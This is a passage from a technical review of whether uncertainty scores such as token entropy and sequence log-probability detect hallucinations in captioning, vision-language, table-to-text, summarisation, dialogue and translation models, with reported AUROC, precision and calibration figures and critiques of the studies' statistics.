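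Low entropy did not guarantee a suitable word either. The Transformer chose some unsuitable verbs even in the lowest-entropy bin, and the same may well happen with objects. Rohrbach and colleagues had found that the most commonly hallucinated object was the dining table, often after words like "sitting" and "top". Once a caption reads "sitting on top of a", the word "table" is easy to predict whether or not the photograph contains one.

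### How strong the relationship is

The table seems to show a strong relationship, but Xiao and Wang don't report how many verbs are in each bin. Some of the counts can be worked out from the percentages. The Transformer's 43.75% is exactly 7/16, so its top bin must hold 16 verbs or a multiple of 16. If they labelled exactly 400 verbs for this model, only two sets of bin sizes reproduce all six percentages, and the top bin has either 7 unsuitable verbs out of 16 or 14 out of 32. The 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 67% in the first case and 28% to 61% in the second. For the FC model, 31.03% fits 9 unsuitable verbs out of 29 or a multiple of that, and with 29 verbs the interval is 17% to 49%. There are therefore too few verbs to show that the Transformer is really worse than the FC model at high entropy.

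In the reconstructed counts, flagging every Transformer verb with entropy above 4.0 would catch only 7 of the 36 unsuitable verbs, or 14 of 40 with the other set of bin sizes. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 would catch about 70% of them but flag 184 of the 400 verbs, and about 85% of those would be suitable. Entropy's AUROC as a detector is roughly 0.68 or 0.72, depending on the set of bin sizes.

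Using their five-model ensembles, Xiao and Wang also correlated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a yes-or-no label for hallucination.

| Uncertainty | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.313 | 0.360 | 0.334 | 0.269 |
| Aleatoric | 0.299 | 0.268 | 0.228 | 0.131 |

They call both correlations weak. Squaring BUTD's 0.334 gives 0.11, so epistemic uncertainty accounts for 11% of the variance in the labels. Binned rates look more impressive because averaging within a bin removes the differences between individual words, which a correlation includes.

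However, a useful score can still have a low correlation with a rare event. BUTD's ordinary captions mention 7,328 objects, of which 5.5%, or about 400, are hallucinated. If epistemic uncertainty followed two bell curves of equal width, one for real objects and one for hallucinated ones, a correlation of 0.334 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86. A threshold that caught half of the 400 hallucinations would also flag about 420 real objects, and one that caught 90% would flag about 2,700. Real uncertainty scores are unlikely to follow bell curves, so these figures are only a rough guide. A correlation of this size is probably good enough to decide which captions a person should check first, but not to delete words automatically.

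The epistemic part had a higher correlation with hallucination than the aleatoric part for every architecture, although the difference for FC was only 0.014. Penalising the epistemic part during beam search also gave better captions than penalising the aleatoric part. But Xiao and Wang don't report a correlation for total entropy, so their experiment doesn't show how much better hallucinations can be detected with five models than with the entropy of one.

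### Larger vision-language models

By 2023, researchers had moved on to large vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a pretrained language model and write whole paragraphs about an image. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) looked for the same relationship between uncertainty and hallucination in these models. They measured uncertainty as the negative log-probability of the object's token and found that hallucinated objects clustered at high values and real ones at low values. They show this in a graph but report no AUROC or correlation.

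They also identified two other factors. Hallucinated objects tended to be ones that often appear alongside the other objects in the description, and they tended to come late in the text. Zhou and colleagues built LURE, a system that uses all three factors to rewrite descriptions, and compared the factors by leaving out one at a time. The full system lowered the CHAIRi of MiniGPT-4's descriptions from 7.3% to 4.9%. Without uncertainty it reached 5.4%, and without position 5.8%, so uncertainty helped, but slightly less than position did.

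Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) report the missing detection figures in *MetaToken*. They asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to describe all objects in 5,000 MSCOCO images and 5,000 street scenes from BDD100K, a driving dataset. The models generated the descriptions by nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones. The hallucination labels came from CHAIR. The table gives the AUROC for the object's log-probability, the entropy at its first token, and a logistic regression classifier that combines these with other features.

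| Images | Model | Log-probability | Entropy | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | InstructBLIP | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| MSCOCO | mPLUG-Owl | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| MSCOCO | MiniGPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| MSCOCO | LLaVA 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes | InstructBLIP | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Street scenes | mPLUG-Owl | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Street scenes | MiniGPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
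| Street scenes | LLaVA 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Uncertainty still predicts hallucination in these models, but only modestly, and for three of the four it does so less well on street scenes than on MSCOCO by either score. All four also hallucinated more on street scenes, with a CHAIRi of 22% to 33% compared with 10% to 30% on MSCOCO. The AUROC on MSCOCO, whose images are common in the training data of such models, may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works on other images.

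How well entropy detects hallucinations also depends on the decoding method. When Fieback and colleagues switched two of the models to beam search, entropy's score rose from 0.65 to 0.71 for InstructBLIP and from 0.66 to 0.73 for mPLUG-Owl, about level with log-probability. They explain that sampling generally leads to flatter distributions, so the entropies of real and hallucinated objects overlap more. Anyone building a detector should therefore test it with the decoding method that the deployed system will use.

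A fixed threshold can wrongly flag many real objects. Fieback and colleagues tested the rule LURE uses to pick out suspect objects, which sets one threshold on log-probability and another on position. On InstructBLIP, it flagged 77% of the hallucinated objects but also 42% of the real ones, with a precision of 17.5%. When set to catch 80% of the hallucinated objects, the trained classifier flagged 16% of the real ones, with a precision of 37%.

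Entropy has not become a better signal in more recent models. In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3.5-2B, on four sets of questions about images. Averaged over the four sets, token entropy had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.65, with the lowest for Qwen3.5-2B, the most recent model. The models gave short answers rather than captions, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

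### Uncertainty about the image

Entropy over the next word does not directly measure how well the model has recognised the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) added random noise to photographs and found that the noise pushed models towards language priors. A model that can't make out an object may therefore name, with low entropy, whatever usually appears in such a scene.

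One alternative is to measure how the model spreads its attention over the image when it writes an object's name. Vision-language models divide an image into patches, so the spread can be measured as the entropy of the attention weights over the patches. This entropy can be high even when the model attends to a single object, because a large object covers many patches. If attention is spread evenly over eight patches of the same dog, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) solves this by first grouping the patches into segments that belong together. The entropy over segments is then 0 for the dog, but still 2.08 nats if the eight patches belong to eight different things. In the paper's examples, attention was concentrated for real objects and scattered over irrelevant parts of the image for hallucinated ones. The method measures spread within one model,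 so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

Hoche and colleagues combine the two kinds of information. They ran each model with and without the image and found that its internal state changed more for correct, confident answers than for wrong or uncertain ones. They therefore gave more weight to the entropy of tokens that depended heavily on the image. This raised the average AUROC for every model, but only to 0.63–0.69. They also warn that a model can be confident and wrong, as when it is shown a picture of a blue orange and answers that it is orange.

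### Trained detectors and calibration

Park and colleagues argue that raw token log-probabilities detect hallucinations poorly because they are badly calibrated. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the tokens it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. Calibration is difficult for a language model because it has to spread probability over a huge vocabulary, while a separate detector only has to decide whether each token is hallucinated.

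To train such a detector, they built HalLoc, a dataset of about 156,000 texts with a label for every token. GPT-4 inserted false objects, attributes, relations and scenes into correct answers, sentences and captions. They built the detector on VisualBERT, a network that reads the text together with the image. They compared the detector with a threshold on LLaVA's log-probabilities. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

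| Text | Hallucinated words | Log-probability: precision, recall, F1 | Detector: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 91% | 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 | 0.91, 1.00, 0.95 |
| Single sentences | 28% | 0.32, 0.94, 0.47 | 0.86, 0.97, 0.91 |
| Captions | 5% | 0.12, 0.30, 0.17 | 0.72, 0.71, 0.71 |

The tie on short answers means little, because nearly all the words there are hallucinated and flagging every word would give the same F1. On captions, log-probability's F1 of 0.17 is only slightly better than the roughly 0.10 that flagging every word would give.

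Park and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a stated probability and the actual share of correct cases. On captions, the raw probabilities of InternVL, another vision-language model, had a calibration error of 56%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts how sharply the probabilities are concentrated, reduced it to 24%. The detector's calibration error was 11% to 16%, depending on the type of hallucination, but it was 21% to 31% for the hallucinated tokens alone.

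The comparison puts log-probability at a greater disadvantage than a real application would. GPT-4 inserted the errors, so LLaVA's probabilities for them may differ from its probabilities for its own mistakes. The detector was tested on the same kind of insertions it was trained on, and it may have learned to recognise GPT-4's phrasing. The labels are also imperfect, since human judges confirmed as hallucinations only 91% of the insertions they checked. Finally, next-token probability also falls when several words suit the image, so it does not measure the probability of being correct.

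Fieback and colleagues avoid most of these problems because their classifier had to find errors that the models made themselves. It still did far better than log-probability, so the advantage of a trained detector is real. But their results are evidence against calibration as the main reason for that advantage. They also fitted the log-probability score to labelled examples, which corrects its calibration, and its AUROC on MSCOCO was still only 0.67 to 0.74. Calibrating a single score changes the probability attached to each value but not which objects rank as more suspect.

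The classifier did better because it had additional information. Its most useful features were how often the description mentioned the object and how much attention the model gave the image. Log-probability ranked fourth of eleven and entropy seventh. Position, which Zhou and colleagues had found very useful, came last. This may be because the third-ranked feature, the summed log-probability of all the text so far, already reflects the text's length.

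Such a classifier takes little computation. Training it on 4,000 captions took half a second, and calculating the features took 0.07 seconds per image. But it needs labelled captions and access to the model's probabilities and attention weights. Fieback and colleagues took their labels from CHAIR, so their classifier learned only about the object types that CHAIR covers. They leave detecting wrong attributes to future work.

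## Testing the signal on text written from tables and documents

A program can check a caption's nouns against a list of objects, but a sentence about a table can be wrong even when most of its words come from the table. A ToTTo model generates one sentence from the highlighted cells, their row and column headers, and the page and section titles. For a table of races in the 1956 Grand Prix motorcycle season, the reference sentence gives the number of races as six, which a writer can learn only by counting rows. A model that Parikh and colleagues tested wrote eight. In a sample of 100 ToTTo sentences, 21 needed reasoning of this kind. Xiao and Wang don't explain why they switched from single tokens to whole sentences for this task, but the difficulty of labelling errors word by word is a good reason.

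### Three bands of uncertainty

Xiao and Wang trained an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with attention for 20 epochs and had it write a sentence for each of the 7,700 validation examples. They ranked the sentences by average token entropy and took the highest, middle and lowest 5%, or 385 sentences per band. Human judges then rated sentences from each band, counting a sentence as faithful only if the table or a reference supported everything in it. They also judged whether each sentence was less informative than the reference, about as informative, or more informative.

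| Uncertainty | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU | More, equally, less informative | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.0% | 100.0% | 72.8 | 7.7%, 70.1%, 22.2% | 0.04–0.27 |
| Medium | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 | 16.9%, 47.9%, 35.2% | 0.83–0.89 |
| High | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 | 4.7%, 15.9%, 79.4% | 1.83–3.74 |

Xiao and Wang don't report how many sentences the judges read, but the medium band's percentages require at least 71. Even with only 71, the 95% confidence interval for that band's faithfulness is 68% to 87%, well away from the other two bands.

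The score works less well as a filter. Rejecting only the high band would discard many faithful sentences, and about one in five sentences in the medium band would still contain a hallucination. Pooling the three bands gives an AUROC of about 0.83. It is probably lower for the whole validation set, because the bands are far apart and leave out 85% of the sentences.

### Fluency and faithfulness

The high-uncertainty sentences were bad in every respect, so the score may have detected poor quality in general rather than hallucination. More than half of them were not fully fluent. A reader can spot garbled text without an uncertainty score, so a detector is most useful for fluent sentences that are unfaithful to the source.

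Xiao and Wang don't report how many sentences were both fluent and unfaithful, but we can calculate a range from their percentages. In the medium band, 87.3% of sentences were fluent and 78.9% were faithful, so at least 8.4% were fluent but unfaithful. That is 10% of the fluent sentences, and the share would be 24% if every unfaithful sentence was fluent. For the high band, the same calculation gives a range of 10% to 100%. In the low band, every sentence was fluent and 1% were unfaithful.

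Fluency therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the low and medium bands. Even at the lower limit, hallucinations were nearly ten times as common among fluent sentences in the medium band as among those in the low band. But garbled sentences could account for the entire drop in faithfulness from 78.9% in the medium band to 41.3% in the high band. A small penalty on epistemic uncertainty during decoding made ToTTo sentences more faithful but less fluent, which is some further evidence that faithfulness and fluency can vary separately.

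Even the difference between the low- and medium-uncertainty sentences may partly reflect how easy the tables were. With a BLEU score of 72.8, the low-uncertainty sentences were very close to the references, which suggests that their tables had a standard form of description. Entropy could then distinguish easy tables from hard ones without distinguishing faithful from unfaithful sentences about the same table. That would be a serious limitation for someone choosing between several candidate sentences, though it matters little for deciding which outputs to review.

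Filtering by uncertainty may also favour less informative sentences. In the coverage results, medium-uncertainty sentences were the most likely to contain more information than the reference. Xiao and Wang suggest that some facts appear in nearly all references and others only in some, and that the model is less certain when it includes the optional ones. For example, descriptions of athletics results might nearly always give the year but only sometimes the running time. A model that includes the time may then have high entropy at that point, even though the time is in the table. The evidence is thin, however, because 16.9% of the 71 judged sentences is only 12.

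### Copying and rewriting in summaries

Summarisation models can also be uncertain for the harmless reason that the same content can be worded in different ways. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, studied two pretrained models, PEGASUS and BART, on two news datasets. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail mostly reuse phrases from the article, while those in XSum are single sentences that rephrase it heavily. At each step, the researchers kept the smallest set of tokens that held 95% of the probability, rescaled it to sum to 1, and calculated the entropy. They also checked whether each pair of neighbouring words in the summary occurred in the article.

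| Median entropy | Word pair occurs in the article | New word pair |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| XSum | 1.20 | 1.75 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, this is the difference between about 2.6 and 9.7 plausible tokens. Xu and colleagues did not label hallucinations, so their results don't show how well entropy detects them. A new word pair may be a correct paraphrase, so an entropy threshold will flag some good rewriting along with any invented content.

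Low entropy can also be misleading when words are copied. The phrases "16 felony counts" and "April 3" are among the low-entropy examples, with no word above 0.1 nats. If a summary attached the 16 counts to the wrong defendant, it would contain an intrinsic hallucination, but the entropy of those three words might still be low. Low entropy also doesn't prove that a model copied anything. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) examined a summariser that mixes a distribution over its vocabulary with one over the words of the article at each step. The weight on the vocabulary distribution tended to be higher when that distribution had lower entropy, with a correlation of −0.47 on CNN/Daily Mail and −0.55 on XSum. The model therefore tended to rely less on copying when it was confident about which word to generate.

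The smaller gap on XSum is a concern because hallucinations are common there. *HALT-RAG* (2025) cites Maynez and colleagues' finding that over 70% of single-sentence XSum summaries contained them.

Entropy also depends on a token's position in the sentence. For both models, it was highest at the start and lowest at the end. On CNN/Daily Mail, entropy fell below 2 after the first fifth of the sentence, apparently because the model had by then chosen a passage to copy. On XSum, it began to fall considerably only in the last fifth. A single threshold for all tokens will therefore flag too many at the beginning of sentences. Comparing each token with others at a similar position should work better.

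### Certainty over whole responses in dialogue

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, argued that token-level uncertainty was too narrow and that certainty should be measured over the whole response. In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a model receives a short text and the conversation so far, and its reply must stay within what the text supports. In one example, the text says that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis at 13, but a model replied that he was born in Memphis.

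The researchers trained four models on FaithDial, a collection of 5,649 conversations, and sampled five replies to each test input. They measured two kinds of certainty. Probabilistic certainty is the mean log-probability of the tokens in the reply. Semantic certainty is an agreement score, for which a separate language model estimates the probability that two replies entail each other. The score of reply i among N replies is

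$$\text{AS}(s^{(i)}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{Entailment}(s^{(i)}, s^{(j)})$$

The table shows how each kind of certainty correlates with hallucination.

| Model | Parameters | Probabilistic certainty | Semantic certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 117 million | −0.265 | −0.165 |
| GPT2-medium | 345 million | −0.231 | −0.146 |
| T5-base | 220 million | −0.205 | −0.067 |
| OpenLlama-3B | 3 billion | −0.173 | −0.110 |

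All eight correlations are in the expected direction and have very small p-values, but with up to 35,500 replies per model, even a correlation of 0.02 would probably be significant. The strongest, −0.265, accounts for 7% of the variance in the labels, and the weakest for less than 0.5%. The labels came from FaithCritic, an automatic classifier, so its mistakes affect these figures.

In a more encouraging second experiment, Wan and colleagues had the model sample five replies to the same input and output the one with the highest certainty. For GPT2-small with nucleus sampling, choosing by log-probability raised the share of faithful replies on FaithDial from 91.2% to 97.6%, and choosing by agreement raised it to 95.7%. Since all five replies had the same source, differences in input difficulty cannot explain the improvement, as they might for the ToTTo bands. The gains were less reliable with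 beam search. On two other dialogue datasets, choosing by log-probability slightly lowered the share of GPT2-small's beam-search replies that were faithful, from 43.2% to 42.9% on one and from 12.1% to 11.6% on the other.

These results only partly support the criticism of token-level work. Wan and colleagues say that Xiao and Wang's experiments were limited to tokens in image captions, which overlooks the sentence-level test on ToTTo. Wan and colleagues' own probabilistic certainty is also an average of token scores. Their agreement score does compare whole replies, but it had the weaker correlation for all four models. One likely reason is that a conversation allows many good replies, and two faithful replies can use different facts from the same text without entailing each other.

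### Evaluations with larger models

*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) compared uncertainty scores on question answering, translation and XSum, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's output was the most probable of several samples. The table gives the mean prediction rejection ratio over the three models, where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. Perplexity is e to the power of the mean negative log-probability per token, so both rank outputs in the same order.

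| Score | Question answering | Translation | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 58.2 | 61.3 | 36.6 |
| Mean token entropy | 54.6 | 53.3 | 32.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 45.3 | 43.0 | 16.4 |
| Perplexity combined with similarity to other samples | 61.0 | 67.0 | 37.7 |

All four scores did worst on summaries. On XSum, the ratio for perplexity also varied between models, from 45.8 for Llama 3.1 8B to 27.5 for Falcon 3 7B. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled outputs differ in meaning, was less than half as good there as perplexity. Vashurin and colleagues explain that scores averaged over many samples measure the model's uncertainty about the input, not about the output the user sees. As in dialogue, two summaries can also differ in meaning simply because they select different facts.

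A newer score based on differences in meaning did better on another dataset, though the different datasets and measures rule out a direct comparison with the XSum results. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.807 for its own method on SamSum, a set of dialogues with summaries. But catching 95% of the bad summaries would mean also flagging 44.7% of the good ones.

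Whether an uncertainty score appears to work can depend on how quality is measured. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 uncertainty scores against 31 measures of summary quality. For Llama 2 on a dataset of emails, mean token entropy had a rejection ratio of 10 when quality meant consistency with the source, as measured by an automatic metric called UniEval. When quality meant fluency, also measured by UniEval, the ratio was −38, much worse than random. The model's uncertain summaries were therefore not the less fluent ones, so the confound in the ToTTo test may not apply to it. But entropy did not predict consistency well either, since two other consistency metrics, SummaC and CTC, gave ratios of −4 and −15.

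He and colleagues also tested uncertainty scores on 100 dialogue summaries that people had annotated, and found that the scores often failed to achieve positive ratios across the different aspects of the annotations. They ran each experiment only once, and 100 summaries is a small sample. Still, replacing human judges with an automatic metric is risky. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of news summaries in which language models' ratings hardly correlated with human judgement.

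### Mixing tables with other sources

None of these evaluations repeats the ToTTo test with a larger model. The closest recent material is RAGTruth, a dataset of 18,000 model responses in which people marked the hallucinated spans. According to *LettuceDetect* (2025), the dataset covers question answering, news summaries and a data-to-text task in which models describe businesses using Yelp data. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) leaves out the data-to-text task because its input is not natural text.

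Including data-to-text responses in a combined test set can make a detector look much better than it is, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2 7B's data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71 on the combined data, while ReDeEP, a detector that uses the model's internal activations, had 0.73. On the data-to-text responses alone, ReDeEP's AUROC was only 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

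Precision can be misleading when most responses contain hallucinations. On data-to-text responses from Llama-3 8B, ReDeEP's precision was 87%, but 88% of those responses contained hallucinations, so flagging all of them would have been slightly more precise.

Dubanowska and colleagues tested detectors based on activations, not uncertainty scores, but the same problem can affect entropy. They note that uncertainty scores correlate with output length. If data-to-text responses tend to be longer or have higher entropy, a score could do well on the combined data just by separating the tasks. It is therefore safer to calculate AUROC separately for each task and, where there are enough labels, for each type of table.

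*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) scores the responses supplied with RAGTruth instead of generating new ones, so it can use the existing human labels. But if the scoring model did not write a response, its entropy reflects how predictable another model's text is. Testing a model's own uncertainty requires labelled responses from that model.

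## Detecting hallucinated translations from model confidence

Unlike researchers working on tables, translation researchers have thousands of outputs that people have labelled for hallucination, together with the model that generated them. They have most often tested sequence log-probability, a score that is low when the model has little confidence in its output.

### The procedure

Guerreiro and colleagues turn this score into a detector in four steps:

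1. Translate a set of clean sentences from the training domain and record the sequence log-probability of each translation. About 10,000 sentences are enough.
2. Sort the scores and take a low percentile as the threshold. They used roughly the 0.4th, which for 10,000 sentences is the 40th lowest score.
3. Translate new sentences as usual and record the same score.
4. Flag every translation that scores at or below the threshold.

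They chose 0.4% because they expected a strong model on clean text to hallucinate at a rate near the lower end of the in-domain rates found in earlier work. The percentile sets the share of ordinary translations that the detector flags, whether or not they are hallucinations. Someone who translates 100,000 ordinary sentences a day will get about 400 flags even if the model never hallucinates. Raising the percentile to 2% would catch more hallucinations but produce about 2,000 flags a day.

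Sequence log-probability comes from one model with fixed weights, so it mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If the score detects hallucinations, that supports using overall confidence as a signal, but it isn't evidence about epistemic uncertainty alone.

### The German–English dataset

Guerreiro and colleagues wanted to study hallucinations that occur naturally, whereas earlier researchers had often made them more common by corrupting the input or testing on unfamiliar text. They trained a Transformer with about 77 million parameters on two thirds of a German–English news translation dataset of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They then filtered the remaining third for quality and used the model to translate the roughly 1.3 million sentences that were left.

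The 1.3 million translations were too many to label by hand, so the detectors under test were used to choose candidates. For each detector, these were the 250 translations with the worst scores, plus 250 drawn at random from the worst 0.4%. After duplicates were removed, 3,415 translations remained for professional translators to label.

| Label | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 |
| Translation error, but not a hallucination | 1,073 |
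| Oscillatory hallucination | 86 |
| Strongly detached hallucination | 90 |
| Fully detached hallucination | 118 |

An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats words or phrases by mistake, such as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia". A strongly detached hallucination, like the Stockholm hotel sentence, is mostly unrelated to the source. A fully detached hallucination has no connection to the source. For example, the model translated a German sentence about opening the windows and marvelling at the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful", and it gave the same translation for a sentence about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry.

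The dataset contains 294 hallucinations, or 9% of the outputs. The two translators agreed closely on oscillation and full detachment, with kappa scores (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 and 0.89. For strong detachment the score was only 0.45, so inconsistent labels limit any detector's measured performance on that type.

Only 44 of the 118 fully detached outputs are distinct. Four of those 44 exactly copy a sentence in the training data, and the others include long stretches that were frequent there. A detector that works on a few stock sentences about hotels could therefore do well on this type.

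### Confidence against other detectors

Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all the translations flagged because the model's attention settled on the end-of-sentence marker were correct. This contradicts a popular theory that models hallucinate when their attention settles there, since the marker carries little information about the source. A related heuristic, the share of source words that receive very little attention, did much better and came second to sequence log-probability. But log-probability also detected nearly all the hallucinations that this heuristic detected, so the researchers recommend using log-probability instead.

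Simple rules based on the text performed poorly. One rule flags a translation if its most repeated phrase occurs at least two more times than the most repeated phrase in the source. It produced no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Another rule flags translations that the model produced for several different sources. It caught only 10 hallucinations of any type and flagged 18 correct translations.

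The most surprising failure was COMET-QE, a neural model that predicts translation quality using only the source text and the translation. Most of the translations it rated worst contained errors, but few were hallucinations, and it missed almost all the fully detached ones. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that its training data contained too few terrible translations. Flagging only translations that COMET-QE also rated poorly would have missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had found.

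Sequence log-probability performed about as well as COMET, a model that scores a translation partly by comparing it with a human reference. A deployed system has no reference translation, so COMET is useful here only as a benchmark. COMET-QE, which doesn't need a reference, did better than log-probability on oscillatory hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore suggest flagging any translation that either COMET-QE or log-probability flags when missing a hallucination would be harmful.

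They also tested the dropout-similarity score that Fomicheva and colleagues had used to estimate translation quality. It is the average similarity between the original translation y and N new translations h₁ to h_N made with dropout on:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{sim}(h_n, y)$$

Another score uses METEOR, a metric based on matching words, to compare a translation with ten new ones generated while slightly disturbing the network. Low similarity is a warning sign because it means that a small disturbance changes the translation. The score found a good share of the hallucinations, so most of them are unstable, which is also why generating a replacement can work. However, it found fewer than sequence log-probability did and required ten extra translations per sentence.

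The sampling method makes these comparisons less certain. A hallucination could enter the dataset only if at least one detector ranked it among the worst translations. If the model wrote a hallucination with high confidence, and neither the attention heuristics nor the quality scores flagged it, nobody labelled it. Each detector's true recall is therefore probably lower than its recall on this dataset.

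### Source contribution and sentence similarity

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used the same dataset to test a more direct idea. If a hallucination is detached from the source, the source should have contributed little to it. To measure this they used ALTI+, a method that treats each layer's output as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and estimates how much each vector contributes to that sum. Carrying this through all the layers gives c_ij, the share of the prediction of output token i that came from source token j. The source contribution of a translation with k tokens is

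$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j} c_{ij}$$

The rest of each prediction came from the text already written. Like log-probability, ALTI+ requires no model other than the translation model, but it needs access to that model's internal activations.

They also tried external models that compare the source with the finished translation. LaBSE turns sentences in different languages into vectors and was trained to rank the right translation of a sentence above others. Its score is the cosine similarity between the source and translation vectors. LASER gives a similar score but was not trained to rank translations. XNLI is a textual entailment model, and its score is the probability that the source entails the translation multiplied by the probability that the translation entails the source.

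The table gives the AUROC of each detector and its precision at 90% recall, first for all hallucinations and then for fully detached ones.

| Detector | All: AUROC | All: precision | Fully detached: AUROC | Fully detached: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
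| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| COMET, with a reference | 0.834 | 19.2% | 0.877 | 12.6% |

Source contribution is much better than log-probability at finding fully detached hallucinations, but about the same at finding hallucinations in general. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because source contribution is averaged over all the tokens. If half a translation follows the source, that half raises the average. For strongly detached hallucinations, the distributions of both scores had two peaks, with some hallucinations scoring like fully detached ones and others like ordinary errors.

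LaBSE was the only detector whose scores clearly separated full detachment, strong detachment and everything else. Its advantage over LASER probably comes from being trained to rank translations, which is close to judging how bad they are. XNLI separates the extremes well but gives few scores in between. It also flags many translations that leave out part of the source, because an incomplete translation doesn't entail the full sentence.

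### What a false alarm costs

An AUROC of 0.83 sounds respectable, but precision shows how much checking it would involve. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the dataset. That is 29 more than Guerreiro and colleagues counted, and they count 29 fewer ordinary errors, so they appear to have reclassified some outputs. Catching 90% of 323 means catching about 291. At a precision of 13.9%, the number of flags is

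$$\frac{291}{0.139} \approx 2{,}090$$

The detector must flag 61% of the dataset to reach 90% recall, and about 1,800 of those flags are false alarms. Its precision is not far above the 9.5% that flagging every output would give. LaBSE reaches the same recall with about 1,120 flags, of which about 830 are false.

Some of the false alarms may still be useful. The dataset contains 1,044 other translation errors by this count, and a reviewer might be glad to find them. But even if all of them were among the 1,800 false alarms, about 750 of those alarms would still be for correct translations.

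These figures don't carry over to everyday translations, because the dataset differs from them in two ways that have opposite effects on precision. Hallucinations make up 9.5% of the dataset because the researchers selected suspicious outputs, but they may make up 0.1% of everyday translations, which lowers precision. The sound translations in the dataset are also unusual, since at least one detector ranked each of them among the worst. Most everyday translations should look less suspicious, so the detector will flag a smaller share of them, which raises precision.

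The detector's precision depends heavily on the share of sound translations it flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 translations are hallucinations and the detector catches 90 of them. In the labelled dataset, it flagged 58% of the outputs that were not hallucinations. At that rate, it would raise about 58,000 false alarms, and its precision would be below 0.2%. If it flagged only 0.3% of sound translations, it would raise about 300 false alarms, and its precision would be 23%. The labelled dataset doesn't show which rate is closer to the true one.

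Model confidence looks like a better detector at a stricter threshold. When Guerreiro and colleagues drew 200 outputs at random from those in the dataset below the 0.4% threshold, only a third were correct translations. The sample still doesn't represent the outputs this threshold would ordinarily flag, because the dataset deliberately includes the 250 outputs with the lowest log-probabilities.

Anyone deploying a detector therefore needs to label a random sample of its flags from real traffic, which gives a direct estimate of precision. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires checking translations that the detector did not flag. If a reviewer reads a random sample of 300 of those and finds no hallucinations, the hallucination rate among all unflagged translations could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require reading about 3,000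 and again finding none.

### When the text is unfamiliar

Log-probability did far worse in a test on text from outside the training domain. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used a German–English model to translate European Union legislation and an English–Chinese model to translate TED talks. Three bilingual annotators labelled 423 German–English and 408 English–Chinese outputs that had been selected for low quality or similarity scores, plus some chosen at random. Detached hallucinations made up 45% of the German–English set and 27% of the English–Chinese set. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

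| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| COMET-QE | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| LASER | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| Classifier trained on synthetic hallucinations (XLM-R) | 0.456 | 0.933 |
| Classifier based on source contributions | 0.914 | 0.965 |

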